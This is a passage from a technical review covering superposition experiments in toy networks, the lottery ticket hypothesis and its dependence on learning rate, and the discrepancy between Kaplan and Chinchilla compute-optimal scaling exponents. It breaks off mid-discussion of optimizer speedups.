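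The second dataset came from Wikipedia. Prieto and colleagues took the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out very common ones such as prepositions, and recorded which of them appeared in each block of 20 lines or paragraphs. With 200 hidden dimensions, related words such as verbs, names or sports terms formed clusters. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when training included weight decay.

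The network gains from placing related words together because their interference can be useful. Suppose two words always appear together or not at all, and the hidden layer has one dimension. If both words have the weight $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$, then

$$W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

When both words are present, each output gets 0.5 from its own word and 0.5 from the other, for a correct total of 1. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. On unusual inputs where only one word is present, both outputs are incorrectly 0.5.

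The same thing happened with real words. Given only "Christmas", a trained network returned about 0.2 instead of 1. In 81% of the test passages containing "Christmas", the other words brought the output closer to 1, and "December" was among the words that helped. The figure was also 81% for "Beatles", which the network could hardly recover without context.

Constructive interference also explains the effect of weight decay. In the filtering solution, where a ReLU removes the interference, each of the $d$ stored features needs a direction of length about 1, so the squared weights sum to about $d$. If the correlations confine the data to $m$ dimensions, the network can instead project the data onto those dimensions, and then

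$$\lVert W \rVert_F^2 = \text{tr}(W^\top W) = m.$$

Here $\lVert W \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of all squared weights. In the two-word example, it is 1 for the projection and 2 for two separate directions of length 1. With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, it would be about 200 for the projection and 10,000 for separate directions, so a penalty on large weights strongly favours the projection. But real text only roughly fits into 200 dimensions, so the projection makes errors and the network still needs a ReLU to remove false positives.

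Both mechanisms operated in the same network. In a model with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues found that a decoder could recover 522 of the most frequent words without a ReLU, and another 4,073 words only with one. The original account was therefore incomplete rather than wrong, since filtering was still common.

In a broader comparison, weight decay preserved the clusters across more layer sizes. One weakness is that this comparison used a weight decay of 4, which is 40 times the usual default for language models. Clusters and a circle of months also appeared in a small transformer with a weight decay of only 0.05, but that transformer had to list the words it had seen so far, which is closer to the autoencoder's task than to predicting the next word.

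Networks that learn modular addition also arrange numbers in a circle, although no pair of numbers occurs more often than another, so a circle does not always come from correlations in the data. Prieto and colleagues attribute this circle to the task, because the network computes with the sine and cosine of an angle. When they kept only the directions that encode these values, accuracy stayed at 94%, and when they removed those directions, it fell to 3%. A researcher who finds a circle in a language model therefore has to check whether the features occur together before explaining the circle by superposition.

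### Overlap without polygons

Weight decay can determine how much superposition a network has. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) varied weight decay from −1 to 1 in a toy model with 1,000 independent features and 10 to 100 dimensions. Negative values pulled each feature's vector toward length 1 instead of 0. With small or negative values, the network represented nearly all the features, using overlapping vectors. With large values, it represented only about as many features as it had dimensions.

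This seems to conflict with the word experiments, where weight decay made related features overlap more. The data probably explain the difference. The network can reduce its weights by having correlated features share directions, but when features are independent, they have no shared structure and it can do so only by dropping some of them.

The effect of a particular weight decay doesn't carry over to language models either. A weight decay of 0.1 gave weak superposition in the toy model, but Liu and colleagues found strong superposition in four families of open language models, with roughly 100 million to 70 billion weights. They suggest that one reason may be the loss, which was cross-entropy for the language models and squared error for the toy model.

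The evidence comes from the output layer, which has a direction for each token. The average squared overlap between these directions was roughly $1/m$, where $m$ is the width of the model. This confirms that the directions overlap, but not that training arranged them neatly, because random directions also average $1/m$.

In fact, there is little to gain from a neat arrangement in a wide layer. For $F$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, the average squared overlap is at least

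$$\frac{F-m}{m(F-1)}.$$

For five directions in two dimensions, the minimum mean squared cosine similarity between pairs is 0.375, which a regular pentagon achieves. For 50,000 directions in 4,000 dimensions, the minimum is 0.00023 and random directions average 0.00025, so the best possible arrangement would improve on random directions by only about 8%.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, therefore argue that being close to this minimum is no evidence of a learned, efficient geometry. With the best linear readout, random directions came within 0.05% of the minimum. They also examined 40 published weight matrices, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from the layers of a language model. All had more interference than random directions, at 0.6% to 20% above the minimum. Sparse autoencoders trained on a model with random weights stayed within 0.7%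 of the minimum, so the extra interference must come largely from what the models had learned. Related features that point in similar directions could produce it, but the measure doesn't show which features overlap.

Even independent features do not always form polygons in larger toy models. *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) used 10,000 equally frequent features, with an average of 50 active. Narrow networks dropped some features completely, while wider ones represented them all. A theory that treats overlaps between features as random noise predicted the loss and the number of represented features well. Guo and colleagues associate polygons and similar shapes with networks that have few dimensions and few active features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) likewise describes small overlaps that average zero when there are many sparse features.

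| Features | Hidden dimensions | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 5, independent and sparse | 2 | Regular pentagon |
| 12, correlated in a cycle | Fewer than 6 | Circle |
| 12, correlated in a cycle | 6 to 10 | Opposite pairs |
| 10,000 words | 200 | Clusters of related words |
| 10,000 words | 800, no weight decay | Weaker clusters |
| 10,000, independent, about 50 active | Enough to represent all | Close to random directions |

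Overlapping features appear in every row and in real language models, so that part of the original claim holds. Regular polygons appear only when features are roughly independent and few are active at once, and a researcher has no reason to expect them in a language model.

### A hundred functions from fifty neurons

A stronger claim is that networks can also compute in superposition, calculating more nonlinear functions than they have neurons. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to output the absolute value of each input. This normally takes two neurons per input, because $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, but with sparse inputs the networks shared neurons among several features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that the experiment establishes the mechanism only in the toy setting studied.

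Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, built what looked like a larger example. They wanted a network with known parts on which to test a method for splitting weights into separate mechanisms. It had 50 ReLU neurons and 100 sparse inputs between −1 and 1, and its task was to output

$$y_i = x_i + \text{ReLU}(x_i).$$

A fixed random matrix $W_E$ first turned the 100 inputs into 1,000 numbers, and its transpose turned the result back into 100 outputs. A residual connection carried the inputs past the neurons. This connection should supply $x_i$, leaving the neurons to compute 100 ReLU functions.

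Without superposition, the obvious solution is to give 50 functions one neuron each and ignore the other 50. An ignored function has an average squared error of 1/6 when its input is active, so the average over all 100 is 1/12, or 0.083. The trained network reached an error of about 0.06, and its weights treated all the inputs alike, so it seemed to be computing all 100 functions with 50 neurons.

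Braun and colleagues were not sure that their network was performing computation in superposition. They suspected that its solution depended less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should, and introduced the term "compressed computation" to distinguish the two. They also said they chose the width of 1,000 because the network beat the simple solution there. This was reasonable for their purpose, but it meant that they had selected a setup that showed the effect.

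### An unintended term in the labels

The shortcut does not return exactly $x$. It returns $W_E^\top W_E\, x$, and 100 random directions in 1,000 dimensions are not perfectly at right angles. Their overlaps are typically about 0.03. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, showed that the neurons therefore have a different task from the intended one:

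$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + Mx, \qquad M = I - W_E^\top W_E.$$

The matrix $M$ mixes a little of every other input into each label, and the neurons have to correct for it.

A simplified calculation suggests how a messier task can lead to a lower loss. Since $\text{ReLU}(x) = x/2 + |x|/2$, half of the task is linear. The calculation keeps only that half, with two inputs and a network that can handle one direction. Without mixing, the linear target is 0.5 times the input in every direction, so the ignored direction has an error proportional to $0.5^2 = 0.25$. If 0.1 of each input leaks into the other's label, the target becomes 0.6 times the input along one direction and 0.4 times along the other. The network can handle the first and ignore the second, with an error proportional to only $0.4^2 = 0.16$. Mixing makes some directions matter more than others, so a network that has to leave out half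 of them can leave out the ones that matter less.

Bhagat and colleagues tested the role of $M$ in several ways, using a single layer of 50 neurons without the shortcut and adding $Mx$ directly to the labels:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Use the original $M$ | Same behaviour as the original network |
| Replace $M$ with random numbers | Similar advantage over the simple solution |
| Set $M$ to zero | No advantage on sparse inputs |
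| Increase the size of a random $M$ | Loss falls until the entries are about 0.03, then rises |
| Train with $M$, then continue without it | Loss returns immediately to that of the simple solution |

If $M$ had only helped training find a good solution, that solution would also have worked on clean labels, but in the last test it did not. The directions that the neurons read and wrote also lay mostly in the 50-dimensional space where $M$ has positive eigenvalues, as the simplified calculation suggests.

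This explanation has two gaps. The 0.083 figure applies to clean labels, and Bhagat and colleagues did not work out how well the simple solution could do if it were adjusted for the mixing. They also built weights by hand from $M$ alone, which beat 0.083 but did not match the trained network, so they had not fully explained how the trained network works. The original interpretation still fails despite these gaps, because a network that really computed 100 functions with 50 neurons should have beaten the simple solution even after $M$ was removed.

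### Training on the fourth power of the error

Removing the unintended term left open whether any trained network of this kind could compute in superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, argue that one can if the loss is changed. (Heimersheim also worked on the two earlier papers.) They trained without the unintended term, so the target was exactly $\text{ReLU}(x)$, and minimized the average fourth power of the error (the $L^4$ loss) instead of the average square (the $L^2$ loss).

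Suppose a network can either get half its outputs exactly right and miss the others by 1, or miss every output by 0.8. The first option has the lower average $L^2$ loss (0.5 against 0.64), but the second has the lower average $L^4$ loss (0.41 against 0.5). $L^4$ therefore favours a network that does all its tasks roughly over one that does half of them perfectly and fails at the rest.

As expected, the networks trained under $L^2$ learned half the functions and ignored the other half, while those trained under $L^4$ had almost the same error on all 100 functions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim divided the standard deviation of the error across functions by its mean. This ratio was 0.999 for $L^2$ and between 0.028 and 0.046 for exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8. The result is therefore not specific to an exponent of 4, and it hardly varied between seeds.

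That comparison counted only cases where the function's own input was positive, which leaves out interference on inactive outputs. The $L^4$ loss includes this interference, and the simple solution's loss was still about 28 times that of the trained network. A better version of the simple solution, which adds a constant to the ignored outputs, had 26 times the trained network's loss. The labels no longer contained a mixing term, so the trained network's lower loss could not have come from one.

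They also worked out most of the mechanism. Each input strongly activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 such sets. The output weights then identify the input from the set. To check this, they placed one input's activation values on the neurons of another input whose set had the same size. The strongest output was the second input's in every case, so the choice of neurons identifies the function.

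As a further test, they rebuilt the network from its sets of neurons and three numbers: one input weight for neurons in the set, another for those outside it, and a scale for the output weights, which they calculated from the input weights. The loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network. Networks built from artificial sets with as little overlap as possible did equally well, at 1.12 times. This is stronger evidence than a low loss alone, because a network built to use the proposed mechanism performs nearly as well as the trained one. The remaining difference comes from finer variations in the weights, which they could only partly explain.

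Borobia and colleagues found a similarly large effect of the loss in 400 small networks of different widths. With $L^4$, interference was within about 0.02% of the theoretical minimum, but with $L^2$ it was 19 to 32 times the minimum. Computation in superposition can therefore arise through training, but in these setups it depends on a loss that penalizes large errors heavily. None of these experiments used cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models.

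## Winning lottery tickets and the learning rate

A trained network usually keeps its accuracy after losing most of its weights, but the smaller network that remains is hard to train from scratch. In 2018 two researchers reported that it trains well if each remaining weight is reset to the random value it had before training. This was true of small image classifiers, but in larger ones it depended on a low learning rate, at least at the start of training.

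### Train, prune, reset, retrain

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed that every randomly initialized network contains a much smaller subnetwork that can match the full network's test accuracy. The subnetwork has to start from the same initial weights it had in the full network, and it needs no more updates than the full network. They call it a winning ticket because its connections happened to draw good initial values.

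They search for winning tickets in four steps:

1. Train a network from random initial weights $\theta_0$.
2. Prune it by permanently setting the smallest weights to zero. A mask $m$ records which weights remain, with a 1 for each weight kept and a 0 for each one removed.
3. Reset the remaining weights to their values in $\theta_0$. The subnetwork is then $m \odot \theta_0$, where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry.
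4. Train the subnetwork, and return to step 2 to make it smaller.

If each round removes 20% of the remaining weights, 21% are left after seven rounds and about 3.5% after fifteen. As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept the mask but drew new random weights. The control should do equally well if only the pattern of connections matters.

Their smallest network had 266,000 weights and classified the handwritten digits of MNIST. They trained it using Adam with a learning rate of 0.0012. The winning ticket with 21% of the network's weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% earlier than the full network. It learned 2.5 times as fast as the control and was half a percentage point more accurate. Winning tickets matched the full network's accuracy with as few as 3.6% of the weights, or about 9,600, whereas the control was already less accurate than the full network at 21%. Networks with two to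 six convolutional layers gave similar results on CIFAR-10.

### Larger image networks

Frankle and Carbin had trouble finding winning tickets in two deeper networks, VGG-19 and a 20-layer ResNet. At the usual SGD learning rate of 0.1, the supposed tickets did no better than the controls. At 0.01 they did better than the controls, but the best ResNet ticket reached only 89.5% accuracy, while the full network reached 90.5% at 0.1.

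Warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually from zero, helped. With it, VGG-19 had winning tickets at a learning rate of 0.1, some with only 1.5% of the weights. For the ResNet, warmup worked at 0.03, but "The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" found no settings that worked at 0.1. The paper lists the need for warmup as a limitation, though the hypothesis itself doesn't mention a learning rate.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, tested the learning rate directly. They pruned networks for CIFAR-10 in a single round and retrained them from either the original or new random weights. These are the average test accuracies over five runs:

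| Network | Learning rate | Full network | Weights pruned | Original initial weights | New random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.1 | 93.8% | 80% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 0.1 | 93.8% | 95% | 93.2% | 93.1% |
| VGG-16 | 0.01 | 92.7% | 80% | 92.8% | 92.1% |
| VGG-16 | 0.01 | 92.7% | 95% | 92.6% | 91.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 93.5% | 80% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 93.5% | 95% | 88.8% | 88.6% |
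| ResNet-50 | 0.01 | 91.1% | 80% | 90.9% | 89.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.01 | 91.1% | 95% | 87.8% | 87.2% |

The original weights helped by 0.6 to 1.2 points at the low learning rate and by no more than the variation between runs at the high one. In every pair, new random weights at the high rate beat the original weights at the low rate.

Liu and colleagues tested structured pruning, which removes whole channels instead of individual weights and leaves an ordinary, narrower network. With this kind of pruning, the original weights made no difference at either learning rate.

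Frankle and Carbin replied that a large network can lose many weights before its initialization matters. This fits the results for VGG-16. With 80% of its weights removed and a learning rate of 0.1, it matched the full network even when trained from new random weights. The reply doesn't explain the results for ResNet-50, which lost accuracy whether it started from its original initial weights or new random ones.

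### Why a low learning rate helps

Liu and colleagues suggested that trained weights stay close to their initial values at a low learning rate. *Lottery Ticket Preserves Weight Correlation* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) tested a version of this idea by measuring how many of the largest weights before training were still among the largest afterwards. If training erased all trace of the initial sizes, about 10% of the weights in the largest tenth before training would also be in the largest tenth afterwards. In ResNet-20, the overlap was clearly higher at a learning rate of 0.01 than at 0.1.

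Pruning keeps the weights that are largest after training. If those weights were also large at the start, resetting them to their initial values gives the subnetwork large weights where the trained network needs them. New random weights don't have this advantage.

Frankle and Carbin had considered a simpler explanation, that a ticket's initial weights are already close to their trained values. They rejected it because the weights in winning tickets moved further during training than other weights. The two findings are compatible, because a large weight that grows moves a long way and is still large at the end.

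Liu, Yuan and colleagues concluded that winning tickets are a symptom of poor training and are unlikely to occur in a well-trained network. Their full ResNet-20 reached 89.6% at the low learning rate and 91.7% at the high one, so a ticket found at the low rate only had to match a lower accuracy. But their conclusion is too strong, because with warmup, VGG-16 has winning tickets and trains almost as well as with the standard recipe.

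### Rewinding to an early training step

Changing the learning rate also changes the full network that the ticket has to match. In *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) called such changes brittle and changed the reset step instead. They saved the full network's weights $\theta_k$ after $k$ updates, then finished training and pruned. They then reset the remaining weights to their values in $\theta_k$ instead of the initial weights $\theta_0$, a method they call rewinding.

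The same researchers extended this work in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019). They first repeated the original experiment, with a full reset to $\theta_0$. These are their results for CIFAR-10, averaged over three initializations:

| Network and learning rate | Weights kept | Full network | Original initial weights | New random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, 0.1 | 16.8% | 91.7% | 88.5% | 88.8% |
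| ResNet-20, 0.01 | 8.6% | 88.8% | 89.0% | 84.7% |
| ResNet-20, 0.03 with warmup | 8.6% | 89.7% | 89.6% | 85.6% |
| VGG-16, 0.1 | 1.5% | 93.7% | 90.9% | 91.0% |
| VGG-16, 0.01 | 5.5% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 90.2% |
| VGG-16, 0.1 with warmup | 1.5% | 93.4% | 93.2% | 90.7% |

On ImageNet, pruned ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 networks also failed to match the full networks after a full reset. Each fell short by 2.4 points and was only slightly better than the controls.

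With rewinding, all these networks had subnetworks that matched the full network at the standard learning rate. Rewinding to update 500 of 63,000 was enough for ResNet-20, and update 1,000 was enough for VGG-16. ResNet-50 had to be rewound to about epoch five of 90. *One ticket to win them all* (2019) independently confirmed that rewinding gives better tickets.

Rewinding supports a weaker hypothesis than the original, because the weights at update 500 already contain information from 500 mini-batches and are no longer random. The researchers therefore stopped calling these subnetworks "winning tickets" and called them "matching" instead. The original claim, that lucky random values make a subnetwork trainable, is supported only in small networks and in larger ones whose learning rate starts low. The weaker claim, that a small part of the network can finish training alone after the whole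 network has trained briefly, also holds for standard networks on ImageNet.

### Stability to mini-batch noise

To explain why a short period of training makes such a difference, Frankle and colleagues made two copies of a network and trained them on the same data in different random orders. They then averaged the two sets of trained weights in varying proportions and measured the error $E$ of each mixture. The instability is

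$$\max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} E\big(\alpha W_1 + (1-\alpha) W_2\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(E(W_1) + E(W_2)\big),$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the trained weights of the two copies. They called a network stable if this value was below 2 percentage points.

Averaging the weights of two good solutions can produce a bad one. A network that computes $w_2 w_1 x$ returns $x$ when both weights are 1 and when both are −1. The average of these two solutions has both weights at 0, so its output is always 0.

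The small MNIST network was stable from the start. ResNet-20 became stable after about 2,000 updates and ResNet-50 after 18 epochs, while their pruned subnetworks became stable sooner. Among the heavily pruned subnetworks, only the stable ones matched the full network's accuracy after a full reset. The others began to match it when rewound to about the point where they became stable.

This would explain why a low learning rate and warmup help, since both make the early updates smaller and so limit the effect of the random data order. It also suggests that instability is harmful because the mask comes from one particular trained network and may no longer fit if noise leads the subnetwork to a different solution.

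However, stability is not enough for a subnetwork to match the full network. In the MNIST network, randomly pruned subnetworks were nearly stable but still didn't match. The link between stability and matching was also weaker with less pruning. In ResNet-20, subnetworks began to match and became stable at about the same rewinding point only when 13% to 51% of the weights remained.

### A stricter definition

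Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2021) argue in *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets* that much of the disagreement comes from loose definitions. Using ResNet-20 at a learning rate of 0.005, they show that the length of training can affect whether a ticket counts as winning. After 78 epochs, the full network reached 88.0% accuracy and the ticket 87.1%, which they consider close enough under the original definition. After 160 epochs, the full network had improved to 89.6%, but the ticket only to 87.4%. At a learning rate of 0.1, the full network reached 92.3%.

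They propose five conditions for a ticket:

1. Pruning removes enough weights to be useful (roughly 60% or more), and training lasts long enough.
2. The ticket clearly beats a small dense network with the same number of weights.
3. It beats the control with new random weights by more than half a point, whatever learning rate the control uses.
4. It matches the full network trained at the same learning rate.
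5. It matches the full network trained at its best learning rate.

A ticket that meets all five is a "jackpot" ticket, and one that fails only the last is a "secondary prize". On CIFAR-10, matching means losing at most half a point. The 78-epoch ticket was 0.9 points behind, so it would have failed too.

Ma and colleagues found no clear jackpot tickets in any of their networks, though one MobileNet was borderline. Secondary prizes were common on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but absent on ImageNet and a smaller version of it. They treated rewinding as a separate technique and found it consistently improved accuracy.

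The VGG-16 result with warmup also comes close to a jackpot. The ticket's 93.2% is half a point below the best full network and more than two points above both controls of the same size. It is still unclear whether the ticket beats a small dense network.

Their experiments also suggest that a low learning rate does more than make the target easier to reach. With 91% of the weights removed, ResNet-20 tickets from training at a rate of 0.01 reached 89.7% accuracy, while those from training at 0.1 reached at most 87.4%. The low rate therefore produced a more accurate pruned network, although the full network was less accurate. For the VGG-16 and ResNet-50 networks of Liu, Sun and colleagues, the high rate gave better accuracy in both the full and pruned networks.

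### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work still finds tickets at initialization in some settings. In *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues (2026) repeated the original procedure with networks that store a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single number. They used Adam with a learning rate of 0.001 on CIFAR-10. In almost all cases, the pruned networks matched the full ones until about 90% of the weights had been removed, but how much they relied on the original initialization varied between models.

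In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) used a toy logic task in which they could read the features a network had learned. The winning tickets' initial weights already placed features near their final positions. This may explain why tickets exist at initialization in small networks, but it doesn't show that the same is true of larger ones.

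In *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) again found that a full reset works poorly for ResNet-20 and that rewinding helps up to a point. They also asked why a mask fails with a different set of random weights. The order of a layer's hidden units is arbitrary, so unit 5 in one network may have the same function as unit 12 in another. They trained two full networks, paired units with similar activations, and rearranged the first network's mask to match the second.

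With 90% of the weights removed and rewinding in every case, ResNet-20 reached 91.2% accuracy with the original weights and mask. A different initialization reached 88.7% with the unchanged mask and 89.4% with the rearranged one. Rearranging the mask recovered a little over a quarter of the lost accuracy, and more in wider networks, where units are easier to pair up. Part of the original weights' advantage therefore came from the match between the mask and the order of the units.

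Retraining the same ticket also gave nearly the same network each time. The copies disagreed on only 3.5% of test images, compared with 10.7% for networks with rearranged masks. This suggests the mask and rewound weights together largely determine the solution before retraining begins.

Frankle and Carbin hoped winning tickets would reduce the computation needed for training, but finding one requires training the network many times. In *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (Arora and Teuscher, 2025), rewinding took 3,058 epochs to prune ResNet-20 to 1.4% of its weights, with 80.9% accuracy. Three popular methods that prune before training took about 160 epochs but reached only 63% to 70%. Earlier work had found that randomly shuffling the masks from such methods within each layer does not reduce accuracy, so these methods seem to determine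 only how many weights each layer keeps.

Arora and Teuscher's own method searches for the whole mask at once and reached 80.3% in 320 epochs. It starts from weights already trained for 7.5 epochs.

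## Scaling exponents and optimizer speedups from untuned small runs

Whether large image networks had winning tickets depended on the learning rate. Untuned settings in small runs have also distorted estimates of how large a language model should be for a given amount of computation and how much computation a new optimizer saves. Developers rely on both estimates when they plan expensive training.

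### How large a model to train

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so a model with $N$ weights and $D$ training tokens costs about

$$C \approx 6ND.$$

A fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. The compute-optimal model size is the one that gives the lowest loss for that amount of compute. To find it, researchers train many small models, pick the best size at several compute levels, and fit a power law, $N \propto C^a$, where $N$ is model size and $C$ is compute. The number of training tokens then grows as $C^{1-a}$.

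Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated an exponent of 0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, estimated 0.50. For 1,000 times the compute, the two laws recommend very different models:

| Law | Exponent $a$ | Growth in weights | Growth in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 0.73 | 155 times | 6.5 times |
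| Hoffmann | 0.50 | 32 times | 32 times |

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their law by training Chinchilla, a model with about 70 billion weights, on about 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per weight. For the same amount of compute, Kaplan's formula gives about 820 billion weights and 120 billion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed larger models trained with a similar amount of compute.

### Three choices that penalized small models

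Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, traced the difference by reproducing Kaplan's setup and correcting it step by step. They used 16 model sizes, from 5 to 901 million weights. These are their results on web text:

| Setup | Exponent | Best number of tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
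| Last layer counted | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warmup as well | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning rate decay matched to each run as well | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimizer settings tuned for each size, no decay | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

The first row should be compared with 0.88, the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found before they adjusted their result for batch size.

They had left the last layer out when counting both model size and computation. This layer has a weight for every combination of hidden unit and vocabulary entry, so it makes up most of a small model. It holds 4.8 million of the 5.2 million weights in the smallest model here, but only 8% of the weights in the largest.

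If the count were wrong by the same percentage at every size, the exponent would stay the same. But this error shrinks as models grow. Suppose the true exponent is 0.5. From the smallest model to the largest, the number of weights grows 174-fold, and the number of tokens should too. Without the last layer, the number of weights seems to grow 2,495-fold, and the compute about 434,000-fold. The exponent then appears to be

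$$\frac{\ln 2{,}495}{\ln 434{,}000} \approx 0.60.$$

This estimate is rough because the undercount also changes which model looks best at each budget. The predicted error of 0.10 is close to the 0.13 that Porian and colleagues measured.

Kaplan's warmup lasted 3,000 updates, or 1.57 billion tokens, for every model. At 20 tokens per weight, the smallest model needs only about 100 million tokens, which is under 200 updates, so its learning rate would stay below 7% of the intended peak. Small models could finish the warmup only by training on more text than they should have needed, so the estimated best model size was too low at small budgets. This made the fitted curve too steep. Porian and colleagues fixed this by setting the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of weights.

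Even without warmup, 200 updates are probably too few. The tuned settings cut the smallest model's batches from about 524,000 tokens to 41,000, which allows about 2,500 updates. They also raised its learning rate from 0.003 to 0.013 and Adam's $\beta_2$ from 0.95 to 0.99. The higher $\beta_2$ fits Marek and colleagues' advice to average over more updates when batches are small.

Hoffmann and colleagues had instead suspected a mismatch between Kaplan's learning rate decay and the length of each run. Correcting the decay changed the exponent by only 0.03, and the final setup gave an exponent of 0.497 with a constant learning rate. Decay still lowers the loss considerably, but it has little effect on the best model size.

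The table applies the corrections cumulatively, so it doesn't show what each would do alone. With tuned settings but the old count and warmup, the exponent was 0.717, so tuning lowered it by about 0.12 when applied first and about 0.11 when applied last. The 0.717 exponent is also close to Kaplan's published 0.73, as expected if the adjustment for batch size worked.

Porian and colleagues tuned the settings at 20 tokens per weight, close to the ratio their corrected law recommends, which could favour runs near that ratio. They consider the bias small, because runs with more tokens per weight already had enough updates under the old settings and had less to gain from tuning.

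In hindsight, a tuning sweep over models with up to 57 million weights would have been enough, and it would have used about a tenth of the compute of one scaling experiment.

### Embedding weights

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute the discrepancy mainly to leaving out the embedding weights, which turn each token into a list of numbers. Kaplan's models used the same matrix for the embedding and the last layer, so this is largely the same miscount as leaving out the last layer.

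When depth grows in proportion to width, the rest of the network grows as the cube of the width, but the embedding grows only in proportion to it. Using the model sizes from Hoffmann's study, Pearce and Song estimated

$$N_{\text{total}} = N + 47{,}491\, N^{1/3},$$

where $N$ is the number of weights outside the embedding. The embedding makes up 83% of the total when $N$ is a million and 4.5% when it is a billion.

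They combined this with Hoffmann's formula for the loss and simulated training for models ranging from 790 weights to 1.58 billion, not counting the embedding. Leaving out the embedding gave exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, depending on which published version of the formula they used. They then trained five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million weights. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted every weight and 0.74 when they left out the embedding. When they used one learning rate for all five models instead of the best rate for each, the exponent counting every weight rose from 0.49 to 0.58, so tuning mattered here too.

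The two explanations are compatible but differ on how much the miscount explains. Pearce and Song consider it the main cause of the gap between 0.50 and 0.73 and expect other differences between the two studies to have smaller effects. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, the miscount accounts for 0.13 and warmup for another 0.10. The two results probably differ partly because of the range of model sizes. Pearce and Song's simulation included models with fewer than 1,000 weights outside the embedding, where the miscount is most severe, while Porian and colleagues' smallest model had 331,000 such weights. Pearce and Song did not test warmup, so their results don't rule it out as a cause.

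### An error in the corrected law

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated their exponent in three ways. The third fits a formula to the final losses of all their runs:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta}, \qquad a = \frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

This method gave $a = 0.454$, which implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's compute budget. The other two methods implied about 20, which is also the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

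In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the runs from the colours and positions of dots in a published figure. Their own fit gave $a = 0.513$ and about 20 tokens per weight. One of the original study's lead authors then confirmed that the original fitting program had averaged the errors over all runs instead of summing them, and that the smaller error values made it stop before it found the best fit. The procedure repeats the fit from 4,500 combinations of starting values, which *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) lists, but this helps little if the fits stop too early.

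The uncertainty range that Hoffmann and colleagues published for $a$, 0.454 to 0.455, should have been a warning. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that a range that narrow would take about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500. The early stopping also explains the narrow range, because the repeated fits used to measure the uncertainty hardly moved from their starting values.

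Rounding $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the paper added a separate error, which raises the data term of the formula by about 13% for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens.

Even when a fit finishes, its parameters depend on how errors are measured. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), fitting the raw losses of 217 of these runs gave different parameters from fitting the logarithms of those losses.

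Hoffmann's model sizes are also uncertain. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* that the published weight counts differ by up to 15.2% from those implied by the published architectures. Refitting the law with either set of counts still gave about 20 tokens per weight.

They then deliberately distorted the counts. Multiplying every count by the same number changed the recommended tokens per weight but not how that ratio varied with compute. Adding or subtracting a constant did change the trend. The fitted $\alpha$ was 0.199 when they subtracted about 40 million weights from every count and 0.481 when they added about 40 million. If $\beta$ stays near 0.37, the exponent $a$ falls from about 0.65 to 0.43 across that range. Kaplan and colleagues roughly subtracted a constant when they left out the embedding, so their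 error does affect the trend. The study reused Hoffmann's training runs, so it could not test for problems such as a long warmup.

### Optimizers against a tuned baseline

An optimizer's speedup is usually the number of tokens AdamW needs to reach a certain loss, divided by the number the new optimizer needs. Late in training, the loss falls so slowly that a small difference can look like a large speedup. If $L \propto C^{-\gamma}$, small changes follow

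$$\frac{\Delta C}{C} \approx -\frac{1}{\gamma}\,\frac{\Delta L}{L}.$$

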